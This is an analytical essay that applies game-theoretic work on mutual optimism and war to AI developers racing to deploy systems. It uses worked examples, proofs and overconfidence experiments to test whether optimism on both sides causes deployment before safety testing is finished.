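# Does mutual optimism about winning an AI capability race cause early deployment?

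## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Mutual optimism occurs when rivals each rate their own chance of winning a contest so highly that their estimates cannot all be right. The idea comes from the study of war, where scholars still argue over whether it can cause rational leaders to fight. It also applies to artificial intelligence, where companies and governments gain by being first with a more capable system. A rival that believes it is ahead may deploy its system before it has finished testing it.

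Suppose two developers, A and B, have each just trained a new AI system that did much better in private tests than they had hoped. Neither has seen the other's scores. Based on its own results, each estimates its chance of having the better system, and so of winning the market. A's estimate is 0.7 and B's is 0.6. Each can deploy now, or spend three more months looking for dangerous faults and risk the other deploying in the meantime. The two estimates add up to 1.3, but only one developer can win, so the true chances add up to 1 and at least one developer has overestimated its chance.

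Mutual optimism doesn't require extreme estimates. As Fey and Ramsay (2007) note in *Mutual Optimism and War*, the two sides' estimates need only be inconsistent, and the sides need not both think they are more likely to win than lose. If each side estimates its own chance of winning, 0.55 and 0.5 are inconsistent because they add up to more than 1. So are 0.8 and 0.3, even though the second side thinks it will probably lose.

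The secrecy and the choice about testing in the example both have a basis in practice. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) write in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* that outsiders can count nuclear missiles, whereas the signs of progress in AI lie in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. In the same volume, Brundage reports that AI companies were giving outside testers between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, while two years earlier a company might have held one back for many months. He attributes the change partly to better-organised safety work and partly to competition.

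### Where the idea comes from

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey set out the thesis in *The Causes of War* (1973; fourth edition 2025). He found that most nations went to war with more optimism than the facts allowed. *The Paradoxes of War*, Lehmann's review of the fourth edition, quotes him as writing that "each of the opposing leaders expected victory". When both governments know which of them is weaker, the weaker one gives way without a war. When they disagree about which is weaker, neither gives way, and they find out by fighting. A Hoover Institution review gives the careful version of Blainey's conclusion, which is that war is "highly likely" if two nations disagree deeply on a vital issue and both expect to win easily.

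Blainey's estimates of strength covered much more than armies. The same review lists seven factors, including the likely behaviour of outside nations, unity at home, prosperity and the personalities of leaders. Blainey also held that a war needs the consent of at least two nations. The analogy with AI is weaker here, because A can release its system whether or not B agrees.

*Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon, gives three possible reasons why sensible people might reach contradictory estimates. Leaders may believe what they would like to believe, analysts may interpret a complicated world differently, or each side may know something the other does not. Fearon counts only private information as a rational source of disagreement, under the strict standard that two rational people with the same information should reach the same beliefs. Blainey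 instead blamed wishful thinking, tracing the optimism to "moods which cannot be grounded in fact". For AI developers, the rational explanation deserves closer attention because private evaluation results (results of capability or safety tests that a developer knows and its rivals do not) are the kind of information Fearon had in mind. Enthusiasm inside a company can also inflate an estimate.

### Optimism on one side and on both

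Here, a developer is optimistic if, judging only by its own information, it prefers the contest to restraint. Optimism is unilateral if exactly one of the two rivals is optimistic and mutual if both are. *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) uses similar definitions for disputes in which the peaceful alternative is fixed in advance.

The definition of mutual optimism requires more than estimates of winning that sum to more than one. Suppose the prize is worth 100, restraint gives each developer 50, and each loses 5 to rushed work and accidents if they race. A puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and expects 70 − 5 = 65 from the race. B puts its own at 0.6 and expects 60 − 5 = 55, so both prefer to race. If the loss rises to 15, A expects 55 and still prefers to race, but B expects 45 and prefers restraint. The estimates still sum to 1.3, but only A is optimistic. Mutual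 optimism does imply that the estimates sum to more than one, as long as restraint shares out the whole prize and racing causes losses.

When the parties can negotiate how to divide the prize, Fey and Ramsay define mutual optimism differently: the two sides' expected values from fighting sum to more than the whole prize, so no split would satisfy both. In Fearon's example, two parties can divide $100 by agreement or pay $20 each to fight for all of it. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth $30 to each, and many splits would give both more. If each is certain of victory, each values fighting at $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much. If they estimate their chances at 0.7 and 0.6, the values are $50 and $40, which leaves $10 of room for a deal. States negotiating a pause in AI development are in something like this position. Two companies deciding when to release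 a product usually are not, so the test with a fixed alternative suits them better.

Researchers disagree about how to define mutual optimism. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar study a crisis in which one state knows the military balance and the other does not. They call the uninformed state optimistic when it is confident enough that its opponent is weak, and the informed state optimistic when it is in fact strong. War then occurs exactly when both are optimistic. Fey and Ramsay reply that a state needs private information to be optimistic, so only the informed state can be optimistic in this case. Their requirement that both sides have private information fits AI developers better, since each developer runs its own tests.

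### Being ahead, being safe and the size of the prize

A strong test result can make a developer optimistic about its lead, the safety of its system, or how much there is to win. Only estimates of the lead contradict each other when A's and B's chances of being ahead add up to more than 100%. A and B may each be 95% sure that their own system is safe, and both be right. They may also both be right that the market is enormous.

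Optimism about safety speeds up deployment even when a firm has no rival. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) begins with a single firm that earns 1 if its system is safe and pays a liability L if it is not. If λ is the probability that the system is unsafe, the expected payoff from deploying over one period is (1 − λ) − λL. This payoff does not depend on any chance of beating a rival, and it is positive when λ is below 1/(1 + L). With L = 4 the threshold is 0.2, so a firm that thinks its system has a 15% chance of being unsafe deploys, and one that puts the chance at 25% does not.

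The size of the prize is another separate factor. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leading and a trailing state that must decide whether to race for superintelligence, and finds that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. The model separates this from confidence that superintelligence is possible at all. Certainty that it is possible encourages racing, while moderate doubt widens the range of conditions in which a pause is rational. Two states could both be certain that superintelligence is possible without either overrating its chance of coming first.

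A single test result can change several of these beliefs at once. If a test shows a jump in capability, A might conclude that it is ahead, that the prize is larger than it thought, and that it has new reasons to worry about safety. If A then deploys quickly, an observer cannot tell from the speed alone which belief was responsible.

### Early compared with what?

A deployment is early, or premature, if it happens before a benchmark date. One natural benchmark is the date that maximises the rivals' joint profit, as if a single owner ran both firms. Another is the date that maximises social welfare, which also counts the benefit to users and the harm to everyone else.

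The joint-profit and welfare benchmarks can differ widely. Suppose that, in the single-firm model of Choi and colleagues, users gain as much as the firm earns, a disaster costs society 10, of which the firm pays only 2, and a further round of testing would reveal any fault for certain. The firm then deploys at once if it puts the chance of an unsafe system below one in three, but testing first is better for society unless the chance is below one in six. At one in four, the firm deploys too soon for society's good, even though it has no competitor. Raising its liability from 2 to 5 would make the two thresholds equal. The joint-profit benchmark is therefore better for isolating the effect of rivalry, and the welfare benchmark is better for judging whether the result is bad.

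Rivalry can also make firms deploy too late. Choi and colleagues find cases in which firms deploy later than would maximize their joint profit, because each hopes to learn from the other's experience. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the welfare benchmark and calls the stretch in which competing developers would deploy but a social planner would still wait the "suicide region". The main cause in its winner-take-all race is preemption, which means acting early because a rival might act first.

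"Deployment" also needs a definition. A developer can use a system internally, release it to a limited group, or release it to everyone. The claim concerns release outside the developer, especially general release. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, treats withholding, staged access and immediate release as distinct outcomes; under staged access, some users can use the system for a period while potential attackers cannot. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that internal capabilities bring profit and risk, and become visible to the rival, only after a deployment lag. A longer lag makes it more tempting to break an agreement to go slowly, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. The assumption about profit and risk may be too simple. Choi and colleagues observe that a laboratory with better internal models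 can make faster progress on the next version, so a developer that thinks it is winning has some reason to keep the system internal and use it for that work.

### Private results, shared starting points and equilibrium

The remaining terms come from game theory. A game is a situation in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. In Fey and Ramsay's example, Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. Each then says whether to play for stakes, with the higher number winning. Before the roll, they agree that every number is equally likely. This shared belief is their common prior, and it means that they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. The number each one sees is private information.

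Suppose Alice rolls a 5 and Bob rolls a 4. Alice beats four of Bob's six possible numbers, so she estimates her chance of winning at about 0.67. Bob beats three of Alice's, so he estimates his at 0.5. The two estimates add up to about 1.17, even though neither player has miscalculated or been swayed by mood. These are naive estimates, which use only one's own information and not what the other party's behaviour reveals. Strategic inference means revising them in light of that behaviour. For example, if Bob is willing to play, he probably did not roll a 1.

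A strategy is a plan for what a party will do given each thing it might learn, such as "deploy if our score is above 80, otherwise keep testing". An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, such that no party could do better by changing only its own. In equilibrium, a developer has therefore already taken into account how its rival acts on the rival's own results. Fey and Ramsay proved that when either party can insist on a settlement, there is no equilibrium in which the parties fight because of mutual optimism. If this result carries over to AI, it could undermine the whole claim that mutual optimism causes early deployment.

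Choi and colleagues also give each firm a safety test that detects an unsafe system with probability β and never raises a false alarm. Suppose 20 of 100 systems are unsafe and β = 0.75. The test detects 15 of the unsafe systems, so 85 systems pass, of which 5, or about 6%, are unsafe. In general, the risk after a pass is λ(1 − β) / (1 − λβ). A firm that tests without deploying keeps the result private, but deployment shows everyone whether the system was safe. The model also assumes that a firm can stop the harm by withdrawing an unsafe system, which will not be true of every deployment.

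### The claim, premise by premise

The claim that mutual optimism causes early deployment rests on five premises.

1. Rivals hold high private estimates. Going by its own results, each developer gives itself so good a chance of winning that it prefers the race to restraint.
2. The estimates survive strategic inference. Each developer stays optimistic after asking what the other's readiness to race, or its decision to hold back, implies about the other's results.
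3. Optimism on both sides matters, over and above what each optimistic developer would do by itself.
4. Optimism about winning brings deployment forward. A developer that comes to think better of its chances, with its views on safety and on the prize unchanged, releases sooner and does not use its lead to test for longer.
5. The resulting date is earlier than the benchmark, and not merely earlier than it would have been.

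The fourth premise is easy to take for granted. Slantchev and Tarar, who defend the optimism explanation of war, stress that optimism explains only why the parties fail to agree, and that a theorist must still explain what they then do that leads to fighting. In their model, one state makes a stingy offer and accepts the risk that a strong opponent will refuse it. A theory of AI deployment needs a similar step between believing in a lead and releasing the system. The fifth premise can fail even if all the others hold. If both firms had been waiting too long, each hoping to learn from the other, some optimism might bring them closer to the right release date.

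The last term to define is "cause." Fey and Ramsay ask whether mutual optimism is necessary for war, or sufficient for it. Their example is a set of offices, each shared by two students, either of whom can turn on the light. Someone who sees a lit office with both students in it might conclude that the light is on because both are there. If they then see a lit office with only one student in it, they have to reject that explanation, because the light doesn't require both students.

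The general claim that early AI deployment requires mutual optimism is false. In the model of Choi and colleagues, two competing firms are identical and hold the same beliefs when they decide whether to deploy in the first period, yet both can still deploy too soon because the first to enter keeps the larger share of the market. The claim that mutual optimism is sufficient is nearly as hard to defend, since a single pair of optimistic developers that kept testing would refute it. In their earlier paper, Fey and Ramsay dealt with the many causes of war by limiting themselves to situations in which war could occur only if both sides were optimistic, and asking whether it then did. This tests the logic well but provides little evidence of how often such situations arise.

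A weaker standard requires only that mutual optimism raise the probability of early deployment, other things being equal. It is closer to Blainey's "highly likely" and more useful to anyone deciding what to do about a race, but it needs the right comparison. Suppose that an optimistic developer deploys early half the time, a developer who is not optimistic never does, and neither responds to the other. The chance that at least one deploys early is 0.5 with one optimist and 0.75 with two. That increase occurs only because a second developer might now deploy early on its own. For the third premise to hold, the chance with two optimists would have to be higher than 0.75.

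## Can both rivals stay optimistic when each sees the other ready to race?

When Alice rolled a 5 and Bob rolled a 4, each had good reason to play, judging only by their own die. But neither had asked why the other was willing to play. In their 2007 paper, Fey and Ramsay find that two players who reason carefully enough about this never play, whatever they roll.

### How willingness unravels

A win is worth 1 to a player, a loss −1 and a tie 0. After seeing their own dice, Alice and Bob announce at the same time whether they will play. If both agree, they play, and each player's payoff is reduced by c, where 0 < c < 1/6. If either declines, both get 0.

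A naive Alice ignores Bob's reasoning. With a 4, she beats three of Bob's numbers and loses to two, so her expected payoff is 3/6 − 2/6 = 1/6, which is more than the cost. With a 3, it is −1/6. She therefore plays on a 4, 5 or 6, and a naive Bob does the same.

A more careful Alice notices that her answer matters only if Bob also says yes, and that even a naive Bob says yes only with a 4 or better. Against a 4, 5 or 6, a 4 can tie but can't win, so she declines with a 4. Bob reasons the same way. A yes from Bob now means he has a 5 or a 6, so a 5 can't win either. Once both players decline with a 5, each would play only with a 6. But two sixes tie, and the players would pay c for nothing, so they decline with a 6 too.

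The table gives Alice's expected payoff, before the cost, for each view she might take of Bob.

| Alice's roll | Bob plays on anything | Bob plays on 4, 5 or 6 | Bob plays on 5 or 6 | Bob plays only on 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.17 | −0.67 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | +0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −1 |
| 6 | +0.83 | +0.67 | +0.50 | 0 |

A 6 is an excellent bet for Alice if Bob is careless, and it becomes worthless only if she expects him to have reasoned as far as she has.

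In an AI race, private evaluation results play the role of the dice. Developer A is pleased with its scores and would like to race. If the race also needs Developer B's agreement, A has to consider that B is willing to race after seeing its own scores. B would be less willing if those scores were poor, so its willingness is evidence that A is less likely to win than A's own scores suggested.

### The general result

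Fey and Ramsay prove that the same thing happens in any contest that meets these conditions:

- The contest is wasteful. It always costs each side something, while a settlement shares out the whole prize, and both sides know this.
- The contest needs both sides. Either can secure the settlement, whatever the other does.
- The terms of the settlement may depend on the facts, including facts that only one side knows, but not on who asked for it.
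- The two sides have a common prior, and each draws every inference that its information allows.
- The contest happens openly, so both sides know when it is on.

Under these conditions, the contest never takes place in equilibrium, whether the two sides choose at the same time or one after the other.

The proof averages each developer's chance of winning over all the situations in which the two would race. In the earlier example, the prize is 100, restraint gives each developer 50, and racing loses each of them 5. A would insist on restraint unless it estimated its chance of winning, given its information, at 0.55 or more, so its average chance over these situations is at least 0.55. The same is true of B. But both averages start from the same prior and cover the same situations, and the true chances add up to 1 in each situation, so the averages must also add up to 1. Two averages of at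 least 0.55 would add up to at least 1.10, so there are no situations in which the two would race.

Let p be a side's chance of winning, r its share under a settlement and c its cost, each averaged over the situations in which the contest occurs. The contest occurs only if p₁ ≥ r₁ + c₁ and p₂ ≥ r₂ + c₂. The two chances sum to 1, as do the two shares, so adding the inequalities gives 1 ≥ 1 + c₁ + c₂, which is false whenever the costs are positive.

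A and B can still hold naive estimates of 0.7 and 0.6 after a good week of testing. But the theorem rules out a race based on those estimates, because each developer would lower its estimate on learning that the other was willing to race.

### How far the rivals have to reason

The theorem builds on two earlier results in statistics and economics. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people with the same prior cannot hold different estimates of an event's probability if those estimates are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on. Aumann's example is a coin with an unknown bias, where every possible chance of heads is equally likely at the start. Each person privately sees one toss and estimates the chance of heads on the next. The one who sees heads estimates 2/3, and the one who sees tails estimates 1/3. When they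 tell each other their estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Agreement takes longer if neither knows how much evidence the other has. An estimate of 2/3 could come from one head in one toss or three heads in four. Aumann shows that the two will still end up agreeing if they keep exchanging revised estimates. Similarly, a developer that hears a rival claim a 60% chance of being ahead does not know whether the figure rests on one benchmark or a hundred tests.

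Rival developers rarely tell each other their estimates, let alone exchange them until they agree. Fey and Ramsay avoid this problem by requiring only that the contest itself be common knowledge. Each rival must see that the other has agreed to compete, but doesn't need to know the other's estimate.

The argument's other source is a result about markets. In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) consider traders who have already made every exchange that benefits them all, and who then receive private information. The traders don't start trading again, even if the information gives them different opinions, because the only reason left to trade is the hope of a favourable bet, and another trader's willingness to take the opposite side is evidence that the bet is unfavourable.

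Milgrom and Stokey also give an example that shows how much reasoning the result demands. Two people consider a one-dollar bet at even odds. There are five possible situations:

| Situation | Probability | First bettor's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The first bettor can't tell situation 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. The second can't tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. Suppose the true situation is 3, where the bet is even. The first bettor knows only that it is 3 or 4, and estimates a 2/3 chance of winning. The second knows only that it is 2 or 3, and also estimates a 2/3 chance of winning, so if both are naive, they bet.

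Now suppose the first bettor also asks whether the second would accept in each of situations 3 and 4. The second would accept in both, since in situation 4 the second would see a 5/9 chance of winning. The first therefore learns nothing new from the second's acceptance. The second bettor reasons the same way and also learns nothing new, so both still bet.

The two bettors refuse only if they follow the full chain of reasoning, which starts from situations far from the actual one. In situation 1, the second bettor knows the truth and refuses. So when the first bettor knows only that the situation is 1 or 2, the second bettor's acceptance would mean it is 2, where the first usually loses, and the first refuses too. By the same argument starting from situation 5, the second bettor refuses whenever the situation is 4 or 5. The bet can then go ahead only in situation 3, where it is worth nothing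 to either bettor, so both decline if they even slightly dislike risk.

A sensible executive at an AI developer might well ask once what a rival's readiness to race implies, find nothing alarming and carry on. In the betting example, that executive behaves exactly like a naive one. The second premise therefore fails for rivals who reason all the way through, but it can hold for clever rivals who think about each other and stop early.

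### Can one side impose restraint?

Slantchev and Tarar object to the rule that lets either side secure a settlement. In their example, there is no uncertainty. Each side has an even chance of winning a war and would lose 1/4 by fighting, so war is worth 1/4 to each. The available settlement gives one side 4/5 and the other 1/5. The side with 1/5 would rather fight, but its opponent chooses to negotiate, so there is no war. The rule lets one side impose peace on an opponent who prefers war, and neither side's beliefs play any part in that outcome.

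They also modify a bargaining model so that the side that likes the status quo can always reopen talks after the other has decided to fight. Every equilibrium is then peaceful, and the status quo never changes. An equivalent rule in AI would let a trailing laboratory demand another round of testing every time the leader was about to release a model.

Slantchev and Tarar also object that a show of readiness may be a bluff. A card player with a strong hand wants an opponent to take the bet, and so tries to look weak. In a crisis, strong and weak states both want to look strong, because they hope to get better terms without a war. Slantchev and Tarar argue that the smooth learning of the dice game therefore breaks down. A laboratory that announces it is ready to race may likewise be bluffing in the hope that its rival will back off, so B's announcement should move A's estimate much less than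 B's signature on an agreement to race would.

Slantchev and Tarar (2010), in *Online Appendix for "Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War"*, show that the theorem also relies on settlement terms not depending on how the parties behaved. They give one side a small bonus for standing firm when the other then gives way. That side doesn't know whether its opponent is determined to fight, so it stands firm if it is confident enough that the opponent will give way. Suppose a settlement with a determined opponent is worth 4/5 to it, war is worth 1/4 and the bonus is 0.05. It then stands firm if it thinks the chance that its opponent is determined is below about 8%. With a bonus of 0.005, the threshold drops below 1%. War breaks out only when the opponent is in fact determined, so in this example relaxing the assumption slightly brings back only a small risk of war.

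For AI companies, the bonus could be large, since a company that holds its release date while a rival asks for more time might gain customers and staff. Fey and Ramsay had already considered an extreme version, in which a side that stands firm takes the whole prize if the other gives way. Both sides then stand firm even when they have identical information and know their chances are equal, so they end up in a wasteful contest without any optimism.

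In their 2011 reply, Fey and Ramsay call the original setting a "thought experiment", not a realistic model of a crisis. They argue that if optimism on both sides can't produce a fight even in a setting built to isolate it, then it is doubtful as a rational explanation for fighting.

The reply is fair but limited. Slantchev and Tarar point out that in this setting the uninformed side's choice doesn't depend on how likely it thinks a determined opponent is, and conclude that the theorem has nothing to do with optimism. But the same logic applies to Alice. Her answer makes no difference when Bob declines, so she ignores those cases. Her confidence that Bob rolled low doesn't help her, because there is no game if he did. The theorem shows that private information alone can't lead rational rivals into a wasteful contest that needs both their consent. The objection is stronger on the separate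 question of how many real contests need both rivals' consent.

### Which AI decisions fit

Suppose two governments agree that neither will deploy a certain class of system until both sign a release, and that either can require more joint tests by refusing to sign. If both get good private results, each may be tempted to sign and compete for the market. Each should then ask why the other is willing to sign. As long as competing is wasteful and refusing to sign carries no penalty, the theorem applies, and two careful governments with a common prior would keep testing.

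Under most proposals for restraint, by contrast, either side can start the race without the other's consent, because a joint pause ends when one side leaves it. A company doesn't need a rival's consent for an ordinary product release either. Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, reach quite different results for contests that one side can start alone, including wars between two pessimists.

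A decision that requires both developers to agree can still fail the other conditions. Suppose releasing now brings each developer an extra 10 in early revenue, racing costs each 5, and each has a true 0.5 chance of winning. Racing then leaves both better off, so they would agree to it even if neither was mistaken about who was ahead. The race might still be bad for society, but early revenue would be the reason they raced.

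The settlement also has to last. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's analysis to states approaching superintelligence. It puts less weight on private information than on commitment problems, in which one side can't trust the other to keep an agreement. A state that expects its rival to break a pause later can't secure the pause's benefits by holding back today. It may race because it fears falling behind, even if it isn't confident of winning. In that case, its readiness to race wouldn't be a sign of excellent test results.

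### Rivals who miss some of the evidence

Fey and Ramsay anticipate the usual objection that leaders aren't perfect reasoners, and extend their theorem to some imperfect ones. For example, a chief executive's staff might send a report whenever tests show a clear lead, and otherwise send nothing. A busy executive learns nothing from the silence, which a perfect reasoner would take as bad news. Other executives see unwelcome reports and disregard them.

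The theorem still holds for such people if they never rule out the true situation and their sets of live possibilities are nested, meaning that any two sets either have nothing in common or one lies wholly inside the other. The busy executive meets both conditions. The executive considers only a lead possible after a report, but both a lead and no lead possible after silence, so the smaller set lies inside the larger. If the executive is willing to race after silence too, that willingness rests on a fair average over everything that might be true, which is enough for the proof.

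The proof does not hold when these conditions fail. A leader who has ruled out the truth can race towards certain defeat. The appendix to the 2007 paper contains a less obvious case, restated here in AI terms. A developer is ahead with probability 3/8, behind on data with probability 1/4 and behind on computing power with probability 1/4. The remaining 1/8 is a fourth situation, which both sides recognise. The developer knows when it is ahead. When it is behind on data, it thinks that it is either ahead, or behind on data. When it is behind on computing power, it thinks that it is either ahead, or behind on computing power.

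In both bad situations, the developer puts its chance of being ahead at 3/5. It compares the good case with each bad case separately rather than with both together, so it counts the good case twice. Its rival can't tell the three situations apart and correctly puts its own chance of being ahead at 4/7. The two estimates add up to about 1.17. If restraint gives each side half the prize and racing reduces each side's expected share by 0.05, both prefer to race in all three situations, so neither learns anything from the other's willingness to race. The developer never rules out the true situation, and its only error is a slight unevenness in what it fails to notice.

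Both versions of the theorem also assume equilibrium, so each side correctly foresees how the other's choice depends on the other's information. The bettor who stopped after one step of reasoning did not foresee this. Fey and Ramsay relax the assumption that people read their own evidence correctly, but still require them to understand their rival's strategy. An organisation could easily be better at reading its own evidence than at understanding its rival's strategy.

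### Rivals who start from different opinions

Suppose A and B have the same evidence, but A believes that larger training runs will decide the race and B believes that better data will. A puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and B puts its own at 0.6. With the same prize and costs as before, both prefer to race. A learns nothing from B's readiness to race, because A already knew B's opinion and thinks it mistaken. The same is true for B, so the unravelling never begins and both can remain optimistic indefinitely, even if they discuss the evidence regularly.

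Fey and Ramsay concede that differing priors may lead to war in their setting. They also prove that any game between flawed reasoners with a common prior has an equivalent game between sound reasoners with different priors, and vice versa. They prefer to model the flaws in reasoning because assuming different priors doesn't explain where the disagreement came from.

The common prior assumption goes back to John Harsanyi, who argued that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann was more cautious, observing that people who respect each other often disagree heartily about probabilities and suggesting that each may suspect the other of systematic bias. That suspicion is enough to block strategic inference. If A attributes B's confidence to enthusiasm inside the company, A will see B's readiness to race as a sign of that enthusiasm and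 learn little from it about B's test scores. Slantchev and Tarar describe a state so sure of its superiority that nothing its equally sure opponent does can change its mind, and that is willing to fight to teach that opponent a lesson.

A theorem by Milgrom and Stokey limits this exception somewhat. It allows traders to begin with different opinions about what they are betting on, provided they agree about how to interpret new evidence. If A and B agree on what a given score would imply about each system, new private scores don't by themselves give them a reason to bet. But the theorem assumes that the traders have already made every bet their original opinions support. Rival developers have had no chance to do this, so a disagreement that predates the tests can still lead them to race.

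This kind of mutual optimism should therefore last longest when the rivals share the least evidence about what matters, such as which research approach will work in two years. It should be more fragile when a head-to-head comparison could answer the question next week.

### Experiments on overconfidence

Surveys are a poor way to find out whether people overrate themselves against rivals, because most people can rate themselves above average without making an error. Suppose ten developers run the same safety test, and the five best pass along with three of the others. Each knows only its own result. A developer that passes has a 5/8 chance of being in the top half, so eight of the ten can reasonably believe they are probably in the top half, although only five are.

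Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, used a better method, in which overconfidence costs money. Participants decided whether to enter a market where their payoff depended on their rank. Chance determined the ranks in some rounds, and relative skill determined them in others. People who overrate their skill should enter more often in the skill rounds, whereas people who simply enjoy gambling should enter both kinds equally often.

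More people entered when ranks depended on skill, and they earned less. According to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, the entrants' combined profit averaged $16.87 a round under random ranking and −$1.56 under skill ranking. It was positive in 77% of the random rounds and 40% of the skill rounds. People dealt fairly well with not knowing how many others would enter when ranks were random, so neither a taste for risk nor general confusion explains the losses under skill ranking.

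The likely explanation, which bears directly on the second premise, is what Camerer and Lovallo called "reference group neglect", as Collins recounts in *Overconfidence*. People who chose to take part because they thought themselves skilled overlooked that the others had chosen to take part for the same reason. Their competitors' presence was evidence of confidence, much as Bob's yes was evidence of a high roll, but the participants largely failed to make that inference even though they had good reason to.

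However, the bias varies with how hard the industry looks. Collins also describes a 2007 experiment in which Moore and colleagues varied this apparent difficulty. Too many people entered when the industry looked easy, and too few when it looked hard. In both cases, participants gave too much weight to their own circumstances and too little to their competitors'. Building a leading AI system looks extremely hard, which might suggest that developers underrate themselves, but releasing one that already exists may look much easier. The experiment therefore gives more reason to expect developers to neglect their rivals than to expect them to be optimistic.

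Professional experience doesn't seem to cure overconfidence. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022) cites research by Ben-David and colleagues in which finance chiefs of US corporations gave ranges that they believed had an 80% chance of containing the stock market's return for the year. The ranges contained the actual return only 33% of the time. The finance chiefs trusted their own information too much, which is different from overrating themselves against rivals but would have a similar effect on Alice. She would give too much weight to her own die and too little to Bob's answer.

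*Fortune Favours the Bold*, a modelling study of overconfidence in war, suggests in its introduction that groups, organisations and states may worsen individual biases such as overconfidence. The study simulates conflict and does not measure how confident organisations are, so this remains a hypothesis about AI developers.

Good formal tests should reduce optimism that comes from a developer's flattering guesses about its own system. Camerer and Lovallo's entrants had to guess at their skill, but a developer can run the same evaluation hundreds of times and learn quite precisely how its system performs. Testing does much less to correct reference group neglect, since a score of 85 on a private test doesn't reveal the rival's score. People also choose which tests to run and which results to show the board. A developer with excellent measurements of its own system could make the same mistake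 as the entrants, and might make it more confidently because its own results are so good.

The market experiments also differ from the dice game in that each participant could enter regardless of what the others did, just as a company can release a product without its rivals' consent. They therefore show that people often fail to draw inferences from their rivals' choices, but not that people would agree to a wasteful contest that either side could veto. A closer test would give pairs of evaluation teams private scores for their own systems, let either team insist on further testing, and record how often both agreed to race.

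## What changes when one rival can deploy alone

The theorem that careful rivals will avoid a wasteful contest assumes that either of them can prevent it. But a developer can usually release its system whenever it likes, so restraint lasts only while both hold back. *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) studies contests that either side can start alone. In these cases, optimism can lead careful rivals into a contest even if only one of them is optimistic.

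### Two developers and three possible test results

Fey and Ramsay's first example concerns a new military technology such as poison gas. A country may have the weapon, only a defence against it, or neither. The same numbers can describe two AI developers, each of which has privately tested a new system and obtained one of three equally likely results:

- **Breakthrough:** the system has a valuable new ability.
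- **Copycat:** the system has no such ability, but the developer could quickly copy and undercut a rival that released one.
- **Ordinary:** neither is true.

Each developer can deploy now or finish three months of safety testing. If both finish testing, each gets half of a market worth 100. If either deploys now, they race for the whole market, and the race costs each of them 5. The table gives Developer A's chance of winning a race.

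| A's result | B has a breakthrough | B is a copycat | B is ordinary | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 50% | 30% | 90% | 56.7% |
| Copycat | 70% | 50% | 50% | 56.7% |
| Ordinary | 10% | 50% | 50% | 36.7% |

A doesn't know B's result, so its naive estimate is the average in the last column. With a breakthrough or a copycat result, that average is 17/30, so A expects 56.7 − 5 = 51.7 from a race, compared with 50 from restraint. A is therefore optimistic with either result, and would remain so if racing cost anything less than 6.7, or 1/15 of the prize. A is pessimistic with an ordinary result. The same is true for B.

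A's decision now matters only if B holds back, because otherwise the race happens anyway. This reverses the strategic inference in the dice game, where Alice's answer mattered only if Bob agreed to play. Suppose developers with a breakthrough deploy and all others hold back. A's decision then matters only when B has a copycat or an ordinary result. With a breakthrough, A would win 30% of the time against a copycat result and 90% against an ordinary one, so it expects 60 − 5 = 55 and deploys. With a copycat result, A would win half the time against either, so it expects 45 and holds back, as it does with an ordinary result.

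The copycat developer was optimistic only because it had a 70% chance of winning against a rival with a breakthrough. But that rival deploys anyway, so the copycat gets the favourable race without starting it. If the copycat deployed, it would only add evenly matched races, each of which would leave it 5 worse off.

Fey and Ramsay prove that the game has no other equilibrium. A developer with an ordinary result never has better than even odds, so it always holds back. A developer with a breakthrough therefore gains 35 by deploying against an ordinary rival rather than holding back. At worst, it loses 25 by deploying against a copycat and 5 against another breakthrough. The three cases are equally likely and the gain exceeds the combined losses, so it deploys whatever it expects the other two kinds of rival to do. The copycat's choice can then affect only races with even odds, so it holds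 back.

If both developers have copycat results, both are optimistic but neither deploys. If A has a breakthrough and B has an ordinary result, A deploys even though B is pessimistic. Mutual optimism is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a race in this example.

### Does a second optimist make a difference?

It could still make a race more likely. The nine possible pairs of results divide as follows.

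| Number of optimists | Pairs of results | Pairs that lead to a race | Chance of a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| One | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Two | 4 | 3 | 75% |

Across many such markets, races would be most common when both developers were optimistic. But each optimist deploys half the time, so the 75% race rate is exactly what two optimists would produce if they decided independently. The third premise requires a higher rate.

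The match doesn't depend on these particular numbers. A developer decides without seeing its rival's result, so if the two results are independent, an optimistic developer deploys just as often against an optimistic rival as against a pessimistic one. It can respond only to how likely a rival is to deploy. The premise could still hold if the results were correlated, perhaps because both developers had used similar training methods, or if one developer learned of the other's optimism before deciding. With correlated results, the chance of a race between two optimists could be above or below 75%.

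*A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (Serena, 2019) considers players who do not use a rival's actions to infer what the rival knows. In the example, developers who reasoned this carelessly would deploy with a copycat result as well as with a breakthrough, so eight of the nine pairs would race instead of five. One optimistic developer would still be enough to start a race, so the optimism would not have to be mutual.

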